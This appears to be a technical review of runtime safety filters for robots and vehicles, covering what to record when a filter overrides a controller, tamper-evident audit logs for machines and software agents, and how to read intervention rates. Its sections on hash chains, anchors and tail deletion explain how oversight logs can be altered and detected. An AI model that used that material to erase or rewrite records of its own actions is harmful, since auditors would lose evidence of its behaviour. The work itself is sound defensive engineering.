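If p_v is closer to p_S than p_0 is, then so is this mixture, for any β above zero. Designers usually cannot check this condition in advance, because p_S depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. The experiments are consistent with the argument, but they measured task success, not the distance between distributions.

A filter can avoid much of the shift by slowing the robot along its planned path instead of pushing it aside. The robot then stays in familiar positions, but it cannot get around an obstacle that blocks the path.

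### Judging the controller by its own proposals

Good results with a filter on do not show that the controller is good. In the sponge task, π0.5 had no collisions with the filter on, whichever demonstrations it had trained on. With the filter off, it avoided collisions in 0% of trials after standard training, 80% after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the last two figures fell to 50% and 35%, but filtered trials remained free of collisions. Collision counts taken only with the filter on would not have shown the differences between the policies or the decline.

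The filter may even determine most of the actions. In one version of the pendulum controller from *Learning When to Act*, the policy chose the command but not the waiting time, and the filter overrode that command on 80.6% of steps. The combined system was essentially a conventional linear controller.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a shield added after training must stay in place throughout operation, and that the controller and shield together may not earn the best possible reward. Performance must also be retested when the filter changes, because a policy trained with one filter may have adapted to that filter's corrections.

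Engineers can test the controller without its filter in simulation, or on hardware where a collision would do no damage. In normal operation, they can save each proposed action before the filter can change it, and later assess what that action would have done. Saved proposals come only from states that the machine reached with the filter's help, so they do not show where an uncorrected controller would have gone next. A test without the filter does show this, but it may not reach the unfamiliar states that corrections create.

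How to interpret a bad proposal also depends on how the controller was trained. If the training program stored proposed actions without a penalty, a request for full throttle beside the wall may be arbitrary, because making it had no consequence during training. It would still be dangerous if the filter failed. An engineer assessing the proposals therefore needs to know whether the policy trained with a filter, which action the program stored and how large any penalty was.

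A filter can frequently correct a controller that would rarely break a safety rule on its own. Hamilton and colleagues tested PPO policies trained on two-dimensional docking with a penalty for violations but no filter. A projection filter with a precomputed safe set altered the policies' actions in about 135 of the 794 steps in an average episode. With the filter off, the same policies broke a safety rule in only 1.2 steps per episode. The two counts may not be based on exactly the same test, because some policies in three-dimensional docking triggered no interventions with the filter on but averaged about one violation with it off.

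## What should be recorded when a filter acts, and how can the record be trusted?

An engineer can judge a controller by the actions it proposed only if the machine saved them. An intervention record holds those proposed actions and the information the filter used to change them. One way to test a record is to give it, with the same version of the filter, to someone who did not see the intervention. If they can recompute the applied action, the record contains what they need to explain the filter's decision.

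### The fields of an intervention record

The table shows one record for the car, which is two metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. A projection filter with k = 1, running 100 times a second, changes the proposed acceleration of +0.5 to −0.417. The clock readings, error ranges, version numbers and measured acceleration are illustrative.

| Field | Entry for the car | Question it helps to answer |
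|---|---|---|
| Time and cycle number | 18.420 s after start-up; cycle 1,842 | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| State estimate | Position −2.00 m; speed 1.50 m/s | What state did the filter work from? |
| Age and uncertainty of the estimate | 4 ms old; ±0.02 m; ±0.05 m/s | How good was that information? |
| Proposed action, u_des | +0.5 m/s² | What did the controller ask for? |
| Applied action, u_act | −0.417 m/s² | What did the filter send instead? |
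| Safety margin, h | 1.75 | How close was the car to the edge of the safe set? |
| Binding constraint | Barrier condition for the wall | Which rule forced the change? |
| Filter mode and solver status | Projection, active; solved in 0.2 ms | Did the filter work as designed? |
| Versions and parameters | Controller 4.2; filter 1.7; k = 1; limits −1 to 1 | Which software and settings produced this result? |
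| Actuator feedback | Measured acceleration −0.41 m/s² | Did the car carry out the command? |
| Human override | None | Did a person change the command or switch the filter off? |
| Outcome | One second later: 0.76 m from the wall at 0.94 m/s, no contact | What happened next? |

An engineer can recompute the margin and the applied action from the recorded state and k. With k = 3, the filter would have passed the proposal unchanged, so an engineer could not tell why the filter acted if the record left out k.

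The error ranges affect the result too. If the car was really 1.98 metres from the wall and moving at 1.55 m/s, its margin was 1.56 and the barrier condition required −0.498, so the filter braked too gently. A reading 100 milliseconds old would also overstate the margin, by 0.3, because at 1.5 m/s the car covers 15 centimetres in that time.

The recorder should copy the proposed action before a clamp or the filter can alter it. If the filter deletes options from a list, the recorder should also save the controller's original probabilities. A predictive filter should also save the rest of its plan, because the machine may follow that plan if the next calculation fails.

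Filter mode matters most for latched filters, whose decisions depend on whether they have already taken over. Solver status identifies the cycles in which a filter such as Agarwal and Raghunathan's found no solution and passed the command unchanged. The override field distinguishes a filter that someone has switched off from one with nothing to correct, since the proposed and executed actions match in both cases.

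The last few fields cannot be complete when the filter decides, because the car has not yet responded. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, which covers laboratories where robots and instruments run experiments with little human help. They split each action into a series of linked events, which can be of six types: proposal, gate decision, dispatch, acknowledgement, completion and compensation (a step that makes up for a failure). Each event carries the identifiers of the events that led to it. For the car, a later entry with the measured acceleration would point back to cycle 1,842, so the software would never have to reopen a finished entry.

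Leaving one field out of a record can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Agents* for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. If a field needed to check a rule is missing from every relevant entry, an auditor's verdict must be "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many entries there are. For example, if a car maker's rule forbids the filter from using readings more than 50 milliseconds old, an auditor cannot tell whether the car obeyed it from records that omit the age of the readings.

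### Why count the cycles without an intervention?

A file that contains only interventions shows when each one happened, but not how long the filter ran after the last one. If a filter intervened 40 times in the first 40 seconds of a drive (4,000 cycles), the file would look the same whether the drive ended then or continued for the rest of an hour (360,000 cycles in total) without another intervention. The short drive would average one intervention per 100 cycles, and the long one would average one per 9,000.

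An empty file is also ambiguous, because the filter may have had nothing to correct, someone may have switched it off, or the recorder may have failed. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem with software agents, where a measure of how many phases of a task the log covers cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. In a control loop, a running count of cycles serves the same purpose. If the file is empty but the count rises by 360,000 in an hour and the mode field reads "active" throughout, the filter was running and left every command unchanged.

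Cycles without an intervention also include those in which the filter should have intervened but didn't. When a faulty sensor overstates the distance to the wall, the filter passes a throttle command that it should have blocked. An investigator would want the record of that cycle most, but software that saves only interventions would discard it.

### Every cycle, triggered events or a mix

At 200 bytes per record and 100 cycles a second, the car produces 20,000 bytes a second:

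200 × 100 × 3,600 = 72,000,000 bytes, or 72 MB an hour

A 64 GB memory card would hold about 890 hours of these records. When a machine records a few dozen numbers per cycle, storing every cycle is usually practical, although legal retention periods can multiply the storage needed.

Recording images takes much more storage. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 0.92 MB, so 20 images a second would fill 66 GB an hour. The laboratory design keeps bulky raw data outside the event record and links the two through a content hash, a short code calculated from the data. The link still works if the images are in a separate store, and a changed image no longer matches its hash.

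Triggered logging stores much less. The software keeps the last few seconds of records in a buffer, overwriting the oldest. When a trigger occurs, it saves the buffer and keeps saving new records for a few more seconds. For the car, a ten-second buffer needs only 200 kilobytes.

The table assumes ten intervention episodes an hour, each lasting two seconds, with ten seconds saved before each one and five seconds after it.

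| Method | What the machine stores | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | A full record for each cycle | 72 MB |
| Triggered | Full records around each episode | 3.4 MB |
| Mix | The triggered records, a 40-byte summary every second, and a random 1% of the other cycles in full | 4.2 MB |

If a system saves data only when the filter intervenes, as in the recording requirement for the F-16's ground collision system, it will not record cases where the filter should have intervened but didn't. Designers can add triggers for a very small safety margin, an old sensor reading, a solver failure, a human override or a sudden jolt. They also need to keep the buffer in memory that survives a loss of power, because a serious crash may cut the power before the software has saved anything.

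Triggered logging also saves less storage as the filter intervenes more often. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the filter overrode most commands, so triggered logging would have stored nearly everything.

The mix records little more data than triggered logging and preserves the count of quiet cycles. For each second, the summary can hold the number of cycles and interventions, the smallest margin and the longest calculation time. The random sample shows ordinary operation but is a poor way to catch rare events. A fault that lasts five cycles has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a 1% sample.

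A sensible arrangement for many robots is to store the numbers for every cycle and use triggers only for the images.

### Three published formats

Zhang and colleagues' minimum fields for a laboratory event most closely resemble the car's record. They form six groups: identity, observation, action, execution, safety and environment. Sensor readings must include units, a calibration version, a sample time and a flag if they are stale or missing. The safety group holds the version of the safety formula, a score for the margin by which the system satisfies it, the gate's decision and any operator override.

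*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) describes software for training simulated drones with a projection filter. Each call to the filter takes the observation, the proposed action and the safety state, and returns the safe action, a diagnostic flag and a value for each barrier. The inputs and outputs of one call therefore supply the core of an intervention record.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check each of a software agent's actions before the agent carries it out. The model writes its reasoning and then a structured verdict. The decision is Continue, Stop or Ask, which pauses the task to ask the user a question. Other fields classify what the action would violate, how the agent went wrong, what harm would follow and where the unsafe pressure came from. An evidence field cites the earliest entry in the agent's history that supports the verdict.

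| Field | Laboratory event | ParallelCBF filter call | StepSafe verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Runtime clock, device clock and the offset between them | None | Position relative to the violation, not clock time |
| State | Readings with quality flags | An input to the call | A citation of earlier evidence |
| Proposed action | In the proposal event | An input to the call | An input to the check |
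| Applied action | In the dispatch event | Yes | None |
| Margin | Yes, as a score | One value per barrier | None |
| Reason | Formula version and gate's reason | Diagnostic flag | Categories of violation, error, harm and source |
| Versions | Yes | None | None |
| Actuator feedback | Acknowledgement, completion and raw bytes | None | None |
| Human override | Yes | None | The question to the user, but not the answer |

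The laboratory format has quality flags but lacks the numerical uncertainty, calculation time and count of quiet cycles that a fast control loop needs. Its gate can approve or block a proposal but not alter it, so designers of a projection filter would need to add a rule for recording an approved action that differs from the proposed one.

Most of the format is also still a proposal. So far, Zhang and colleagues have built software that stores commands, device events and raw bytes in a database, with each item's arrival time. They have not yet tested whether anyone can replay an experiment from the records.

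ParallelCBF's audit tools monitor training runs rather than individual filter interventions. A watchdog compares training measurements with limits the researchers set in advance, and a rolling buffer saves recent measurements to disk if the watchdog halts the run. In one case, a policy trained on 31,415 simulated flights failed its test, and the watchdog stopped the next stage of training. The saved buffer contained the history of the training error and similar statistics, which helped Ma and colleagues find the cause. An investigator of a single drone's near miss would also need the output of each filter call, which these tools do not save.

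Even that output does not directly identify the binding constraint. One of ParallelCBF's barriers uses squared distance and the other uses plain distance, so the barrier with the smaller value is not necessarily the one that changed the action.

StepSafe links each decision to the specific earlier event that justified it, a link the physical formats mostly lack. But it only allows, questions or blocks an action, so its verdict never contains a replacement. Its explanations also come from a trained model, and there is no formula for checking a category of harm as there is for recomputing the car's margin from its position and speed. In tests, the smaller StepSafe model scored 53.0 on Youden's J, the percentage of unsafe cases caught minus the percentage of safe cases wrongly flagged. A perfect monitor would score 100, so some verdicts in such a log will be wrong.

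### A recorder the controller cannot write to

The controller is the unverified part, so it should not be able to change the evidence about its own behaviour. The filter can send the recorder a copy of each proposed action as it arrives. The controller then needs no access to the recorder's storage, and a fault in the controller cannot overwrite earlier entries.

Software agents need the same separation. Li (2026) describes *OpenClaw PRISM*, a security layer for such agents, and lists audit records among the things an attacker may try to alter. PRISM runs its checks in a plug-in, with optional services alongside it, and can route the dashboard's entries through a single writer. The protection assumes that no attacker controls the whole computer. On a robot, a recorder with its own processor and storage would depend less on that assumption.

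The recorder also needs to be partly independent of the filter. Suppose the filter calculates −0.417 but a programming error in its output stage sends +0.417 to the actuators. If the filter logs its own calculation, the log will show the correct number even though the car speeds up. A recorder that reads the command on the wire to the actuators would capture the error. The laboratory format allows this check by linking each event to the raw bytes that the software sent to the device.

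### Clocks and missing entries

An investigator often has to combine records from several computers, each with its own clock. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second will be 72 milliseconds fast after an hour, which is more than seven of the car's cycles. If the filter logs a braking command at 18.420 seconds and the brake unit's clock is 30 milliseconds slow, the brake unit might log the start of braking at 18.400, so the brakes would appear to have acted before the filter sent the command.

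Zhang and colleagues propose storing both the device's own time and the time on a shared monotonic clock, which never moves backwards, as an ordinary clock can when the computer corrects it. Their records also include the measured offset between clocks and the drift, so that an investigator can put events in order afterwards. Arrival order is not enough, because messages from one device may take longer than those from another.

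Cycle numbers help reveal missing entries. If entry 1,843 follows entry 1,841, entry 1,842 is missing. Identifiers that are unique but not consecutive, like those in the laboratory format, reveal less. A missing event can be detected if a later event lists it as a cause, but the loss of the last event in a series may go unnoticed.

A stronger check compares two separate counts. If the brake unit received 360,000 commands in an hour and the recorder has 359,988 entries, 12 entries are missing. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging the actions of software agents, plans such a test. Its evaluation will deliberately restart components and interrupt services, then compare the calls that reached their destination with the entries in the log. The target is a 100% match, and any gap counts as a defect.

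### What should happen if logging fails?

Published designs handle recording failures in opposite ways. In the laboratory system, the software may start a new action only after it has durably stored the proposal and the gate's decision, so a storage failure prevents the action. In PRISM, the security checks keep working even if the audit log misses some entries.

Each choice suits its setting. A laboratory robot loses very little by waiting for a disk write before it heats a flask, and an unrecorded step could weaken the experiment as evidence. PRISM is mainly meant to block attacks, so it would make little sense for a full disk to switch off that protection.

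A moving machine needs both behaviours at different times. A car that could not brake until it had saved a log entry would be dangerous. When the monitor in the laboratory design detects a problem, the software blocks pending actions and begins its safe response before it logs the decision. A physical system should likewise never delay recovery to write a log entry. If the recorder fails, the machine can finish reaching a safe state, alert an operator, and then start no new tasks until someone repairs the recorder.

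### Hash chains and signatures, step by step

A separate recorder protects the log from the controller, but a person with access to the recorder can still change an entry. A tamper-evident log can make the change detectable, though it cannot prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns data of any length into a 32-byte code. The same data always gives the same code, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same code. A hash chain includes the code of each entry in the calculation for the next:

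H_n = SHA-256(record_n + H_{n−1})

where the plus sign means joining the two pieces of data end to end. The recorder does the following in each cycle:

1. It assembles the new record.
2. It attaches the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates the hash of the combination.
4. It stores the record and both hashes.

An auditor verifies the log by recomputing the hashes from the first entry. Suppose someone changes the applied action in cycle 1,842 from −0.417 to −1 to make it look as though the filter braked fully. The record no longer matches its hash. If the person also replaces that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 1,843.

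The only way left to hide the change is to recalculate every later hash. A plain chain doesn't prevent this, and the recalculation is fast. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging tool for data-processing and AI workflows, can record about 44,600 chained events a second on a single processor core. At that speed, someone could rebuild an hour of the car's log in eight seconds.

The log therefore needs something that the person altering it does not have. There are several options:

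- An anchor is a copy of the latest hash in a place that the person cannot reach, such as another organisation's server. A rebuilt chain will not match it.
- A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation. Without the key, nobody can produce valid codes. But an auditor needs the same key to check them, so the auditor could also forge them.
- A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Checking the log does not make it possible to forge it.

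PRISM combines a chain with keyed hashes and periodic anchors. Nian and colleagues rank such protections from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, and level 1 is an append-only log, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries but no cryptography protects their contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can check. The existing laboratory database only appends entries in normal use, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further protection against someone with administrator access.

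Deleting entries from the end is harder to detect than changing one in the middle. If someone removes the last 500 entries before a crash, the remaining chain and its signatures are still valid. If the recorder anchors the chain by sending the latest hash and cycle number to another server once a minute, a person can remove at most the last minute, or 6,000 entries, without contradicting an anchor. A final entry that marks a normal shutdown also helps, because its absence is a reason to look for missing data.

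A chained log contains only what the software writes to it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a signed, chained log of every action that its security system for software agents allows. A safety filter's log also needs the proposed actions that the filter rejected or changed.

### What does the protection cost?

Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per action with Aegis, a tool they built to check software agents' actions before they take effect. In 1,000 consecutive checks, 5% took longer than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% took longer than 23.1. These times cover the whole check, including a web request, a search for signs of risk and a comparison with policy. The same process produces signed, chained records, but the figures do not separate out the time spent on signing and chaining.

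Other papers on software agents report times for smaller steps. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) covers individual cryptographic operations, *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) covers writing a chained log entry, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) covers sealing a record with a Merkle hash, which combines many hashes into one.

| Source | What the time covers | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Updating a hash chain | under 0.015 |
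| *AuditWeave* | Recording one chained event | about 0.02 |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing a chained entry to memory | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Making one signature | about 0.10 |
| *Proof of Execution* | Sealing one record | 0.8 |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing a chained entry to a database | 6.3 |
| Nian and colleagues | The whole check, including the record | 8.3 |

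Updating a chain and making a signature would together take about 0.12 milliseconds, or just over 1% of the car's 10-millisecond cycle. The database write would take up most of the cycle, and a check as slow as the one in Aegis would often overrun it. Nian and colleagues compare such delays with the 1 to 30 seconds that an agent waits for a language model, and for that agent they hardly matter. The cryptography is fast enough for a control loop, but the storage and communication around it may not be.

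Designers can keep slow disk writes out of the control loop by having the filter pass each record to a buffer, which another processor writes to disk, but a crash can destroy whatever is still in the buffer. They can also sign the records less often. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one signature a second protects all 100 records from that second, although the newest ones remain unsigned for up to a second.

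Most of the measurements are medians or approximate figures, but a control loop has to allow for the slowest case on its own hardware. The measurements also come from software running on general-purpose computers, and the small processors in robots and spacecraft may be much slower.

### Was the entry true when the recorder wrote it?

Tamper evidence can show that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true when written.

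Suppose the car's position sensor overstates the distance to the wall by one metre. The car is two metres away at 1.5 m/s, but the filter receives a position of −3. It calculates a margin of 3.75 instead of 1.75 and applies +0.25 instead of −0.417. The recorder stores, chains and signs the filter's values. The car later hits the wall. Every hash and signature is valid, and an engineer who recomputes the filter's decision gets the recorded result, because the filter calculated correctly from a false position.

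Evidence from a separate source can expose the error. If the recorder has its own distance sensor, the two readings will differ by a metre. The crash site can also expose it, because the log will place the car a metre short of the wall at the moment of impact. The recorder in Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues' flight test would have stored the same error as the filter, because the two shared their position reports.

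A recorded version number can also be wrong, for example if the recorder copies "controller 4.2" from a settings file that nobody updated after installing 4.3. It is better to calculate a hash of the software that is actually loaded. Nguyen and Husain's system makes a related check on software agents by comparing the running model, a chosen tool and the agent's instructions with approved versions. In their simulation, attacks that secretly replaced the model always succeeded without this check and never with it. The check ran only once, when a request first entered the system, so it would not detect a later change. A machine that runs for days would need to repeat the calculation and record the result each time.

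## How often do filters intervene, and what does the rate mean?

If engineers record every cycle, they can calculate an intervention rate by counting interventions and dividing by the amount of operation. The rate depends on how large a change must be to count as an intervention and on how they measure operation. A published rate means very little without those two definitions.

### One log, several rates

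Suppose the car's filter runs ten times a second and its log covers 1,000 cycles, or 100 seconds of driving. The filter changes 40 commands, in four episodes of ten cycles each. In three of the episodes, it reduces the proposed acceleration by 0.02 m/s². In the fourth, the recovery controller takes over, and the applied acceleration differs from the proposed one by 0.9 m/s².

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
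|---|---|---|
| Share of cycles altered | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Share altered, ignoring changes below 0.05 | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| Episodes per hour | 4 ÷ 100 s × 3,600 | 144 |
| Episodes per hour, ignoring changes below 0.05 | 1 ÷ 100 s × 3,600 | 36 |
| Time under recovery control | 10 × 0.1 s | 1 second, or 1% |
| Average size of a correction | (30 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.9) ÷ 40 | 0.24 m/s² |
| Total correction over time | 9.6 × 0.1 s | 0.96 m/s |

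These figures all describe the same drive. The ten large changes account for a quarter of the altered cycles but 94% of the total correction. Counting altered cycles requires some threshold, because rounding alone can make two otherwise equal commands differ in the last digit.

The denominator matters just as much. At 1.5 m/s, the car covers 150 metres in this log, so the four episodes amount to 27 per kilometre. At 15 m/s, they would amount to 2.7 per kilometre, but the hourly rate would still be 144. If the car were parked for half the log and the engineers excluded those cycles, the share of cycles altered would double to 8%.

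Episode counts also need a rule about gaps. A single unaltered cycle in the middle of an episode splits it in two, so four episodes become five unless the engineers merge runs that are close together. Latching affects the count too. For example, the car's unlatched filter braked twice on an approach that the latched one handled in a single episode.

Utilisation is the share of time that the unverified controller is in use. It suits a switching filter, where exactly one of the two controllers is running at any time. In this log, utilisation could be 99% if only the one second under the recovery controller counts as time out of use, or 96% if every trimmed command counts too.

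The safety margin h at the first altered cycle of each episode is also useful. With the car two metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s and a command of +0.5, the projection filter with k = 1 first alters the command at a margin of 1.75. The switching filter doesn't alter it until the margin is 0.05, because it acts only near the boundary of the safe set.

### False alarms and missed detections

None of these measures separates necessary interventions from nuisance ones. Suppose engineers review the log and judge that 10 of the 40 changes were necessary and 30 were not. They also find two commands among the other 960 that the filter should have changed. That makes 12 dangerous commands and 988 safe ones, and three different error rates:

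- 75% of interventions were unnecessary (30 of 40);
- the filter raised a false alarm on 3% of safe commands (30 of 988);
- it missed 17% of dangerous commands (2 of 12).

When danger is rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 3% for a filter whose interventions are mostly unnecessary.

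Engineers need a criterion for judging whether an intervention was necessary. One example is the F-16 designers' rule that an activation is a nuisance if more than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. With such a rule, engineers can identify nuisance activations from a log instead of relying on a pilot's annoyance. In the car example, the projection filter acts 0.37 seconds before it has to, because a car that kept accelerating at +0.5 would take that long to reach the point where only full braking could prevent a crash. This is not a nuisance under the F-16 limit, but it would be under a limit of 0.2 seconds. Designers chose the F-16 limit for fighter pilots, and there is no evidence that it suits a warehouse robot.

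A stricter criterion counts a correction as necessary only if the machine would have broken a safety rule without the filter. Most of the corrections to Hamilton and colleagues' penalty-trained docking policies were probably unnecessary by this criterion, since those policies rarely broke a rule when run without the filter.

Missed detections are harder to count because the filter doesn't change a command it wrongly passes. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use the rate of missed detections as the main safety statistic for a learned collision predictor because they consider missing a collision worse than rejecting a safe action. They report that their predictor misses 14% of collisions in simulation, compared with 21% for a simpler one.

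Those two figures are doubtful. Zhong and colleagues set each predictor's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on one part of the data, then measured misses on another part. Random guessing with such a threshold should miss about 10% on both parts, but the paper lists a miss rate of 88% for it. That number would fit the share of safe cases wrongly flagged, so the column may be mislabeled.

### A humanoid robot at two switches

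In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a projection filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to work one of two switches mounted side by side on a wall, while the filter kept the robot's tool at least five centimetres from the other switch. In six rounds from each of two standing positions, the filter altered 8.45% of "eligible cycles" when the robot stood about 48.5 centimetres from the wall and 26.78% when it stood about 41 centimetres away.

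Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers measure how often the filter acts, not how hard the task is. The position, the choice of target and the time spent near the boundary all differed. They suggest that geometry explains much of the gap, because the tool rested 28.5 centimetres from the forbidden switch in one position and only 12.3 centimetres in the other.

Both figures include interventions that the operator provoked deliberately, so they don't measure how often the filter intervenes in ordinary work. In every round, after finishing with the target, the operator pushed the tool towards the wrong switch until the filter stopped it, and a longer push would have raised the rate.

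The paper does not define "eligible", which makes its headline rates hard to compare with its other counts. Across both positions, the software produced a command to send in 22,516 cycles. Of those commands, 71.4% were the operator's own and 28.6% were not. The 28.6% is outside the range of 8.45% to 26.78% where the combined figure would have to fall if this breakdown used the same definition as the headline rates. One likely reason is that 10.1% of the commands changed only to respect the robot's own joint limits. Leaving those out gives 18.6%, which is within the range.

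The arm held still 158 times because the filter had no acceptable command ready, and 148 of these holds lasted no more than two cycles. The longest lasted 61 seconds (3,069 cycles) because the tool had moved past the edge of the modelled switch box to a place where the software could not build its constraints. The arm stayed there until the operator requested a manual return. An episode count would hide the length of this hold, which a time measure would show. It is less than 1% of the holds by number, but its cycles would make up 12% of the total if they were added to the 22,516 above.

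Continued pushing at the boundary made the arm automatically return to its starting pose. This happened 17 times, in 11 of the 12 rounds. One could report this as an average of 1.4 returns per round, or as at least one return in 92% of rounds.

The gap at each return also depends on how it is measured. The gap measured by the arm's joint sensors was always under the 50-millimetre limit, between 49.04 and 49.97 millimetres. The gap calculated from the commanded pose, which the real arm follows with a short delay, was never below 50 millimetres, and in two returns it was still about 61.

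### Similar rates, different results

In other published results, the share of control cycles that the filter altered ranges from 1.7%, for one of the filters that protected a battery's terminals, to 80.6%, for a pendulum controller that the filter had largely replaced. Comparing these rates across machines is pointless, and even within one experiment the rate can be a poor guide to how well the system works.

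Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robot control company, simulated a robot arm with several ways of choosing among 16 candidate actions. A filter with a model of the robot rejected unsafe candidates. If none survived, the robot used a fallback, such as a safe stop. Each row below comes from 600 episodes:

| Configuration | Rejection rate | Fallback rate | Collisions | Robot stuck | Tasks completed |
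|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 18% | 12% | 54% |
| Filter only | 16% | 11% | 4% | 17% | 55% |
| Filter, random choice | 15% | 12% | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Filter, learned ranking | 14% | 8% | 3% | 9% | 62% |
| Filter, best choice in hindsight | 14% | 8% | 1% | 4% | 74% |

The rejection rate differs little among the four filtered versions, while task completion ranges from 31% to 74%. The differences in rejection rate are small enough to be due to chance. If the rate is a share of episodes, a rate near 15% over 600 episodes has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

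A reported rejection rate may not show how often a filter changes what the robot does. One paper calls its measure an "action rejection rate" but labels the table's percentages as episode-level rates. If the measure is the share of candidate actions rejected, a rejection may change nothing, because the robot may have preferred another candidate anyway. The paper also has an "intervention" column, but it counts people taking over and is 21% even with no filter.

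Zhong and colleagues include the rejection and fallback rates to identify a robot that is safe because it doesn't move. The rates help, but the "stuck" and "completed" columns show this more clearly. Random choice has a lower collision rate than no filter, and only those two columns make its poor performance obvious.

Miller and colleagues report utilisation for a simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another at a set distance. They compared three switching rules. One simulates the next stretch of driving, one computes every position the car could reach, and one is a neural network trained to switch. The table gives utilisation from three starting conditions, and whether the car broke its distance rule:

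| Starting condition | Simulated look-ahead | Worst-case look-ahead | Learned switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8%, safe | 12.1%, safe | 54.3%, safe |
| 2 | 65.8%, violation | 14.8%, violation | 64.9%, safe |
| 3 | 67.1%, violation | 18.8%, safe | 72.2%, safe |

The run with the highest utilisation in the table had no violation. One of the runs with the lowest utilisation did have one, because the car got too close even though the recovery controller was in charge 85% of the time.

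This last result is strange. For cruise control, Miller and colleagues used a set of states from which the recovery controller works, so a car that starts inside the set should have no violations. The altered starting condition may have put the car outside that set. The published time to collision for that run, minus 19 seconds, is so far from the others that it may be a mistake.

### Test flights and service flights

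During development, the F-16's ground collision system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's article *Point of Recovery* in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine. That is about 16 per flight, a rate that would be unacceptable in normal flying. It was that high because the testers were trying to trigger the system.

By 2016 the Air Force had fitted the software to more than 600 F-16s, and Shapiro counts four confirmed saves. Dividing the saves by the number of aircraft would not give an operational rate of intervention. A save is an activation that prevented a crash, so the count leaves out nuisance activations and those where the pilot would have recovered anyway. The article also does not give the hours flown, which are needed to calculate the rate.

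The test figure is still evidence of what happens once the system activates. To estimate how often it activates in service, an analyst would need a count of all activations, including unwelcome ones, and the flying hours of the aircraft that carried the system.

A missing denominator had already caused problems in the programme. The Air Force halted work on the system in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began reviewing the case in 2003 and found that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". He obtained the flying hours, recalculated, and concluded that the system addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. His analysis helped win approval for the system.

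### What can a high, low, rising or zero rate mean?

A high intervention rate may come from a bad controller, a cautious filter, difficult surroundings or a test designed to trigger the filter. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example of caution, in which the untrusted controller would move a machine back and forth between two safe states forever. The recovery controller can keep the machine safe from one of those states but would cause a failure from the other. A filter that only allows states where recovery works never lets the untrusted controller act, so utilisation is zero even though that controller would never have broken a rule.

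The filter's response can also raise the intervention rate. This probably happened when Cao and colleagues' filter held the arm still beside the battery and the policy kept repeating the rejected command.

A low intervention rate can mean that a good controller is running on an easy route, or that the filter has loose settings or a sensor that overstates every distance. Engineers can tell these apart by checking how close the machine came to danger in the cycles where the filter did not intervene. If the rate is low and the smallest margins are shrinking, the filter is probably failing to intervene when it should.

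A rise in the rate may come from a change to the filter, the route or the way of counting, so these should be checked first. If none of them has changed, the controller may be getting worse or other traffic may be getting heavier. The system can also become less safe without the rate rising. For example, if the car's brakes wear out and nobody updates the filter's model, the computed margins stay the same and the filter intervenes as often as before, but each intervention starts too late.

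An intervention rate of zero is ambiguous unless the log also shows that the filter was on. Even then, its meaning depends on how many hours the system operated.

### How much does a quiet period prove?

Suppose interventions happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

Setting the probability of no interventions in T hours, e^(−λT), equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate λ is 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no interventions in that time would be less than 5%.

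One intervention in the same 3,000 hours would raise the bound to about one per 630 hours. The best estimate would be one per 3,000 hours, but with so little data, the true rate could be almost five times as high.

The rule applies to trials as well as hours. No failures in 1,670 fly-ups gives an upper bound of about 0.18% per fly-up, for conditions like those in the tests. In another experiment, Miller and colleagues ran each switching rule on 100 randomised scenarios and recorded no violations, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3%.

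Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To support a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours, the civil aviation standard for "extremely improbable", a fleet would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines running day and night about 340 years.

Both assumptions often fail. The rate is not constant if 2,900 of the 3,000 hours were on motorways and the car now drives in a city. After a software update, only hours on the new version count, unless the engineers can argue that the change does not affect safety. With 100 quiet hours on that version, the bound is one per 33 hours.

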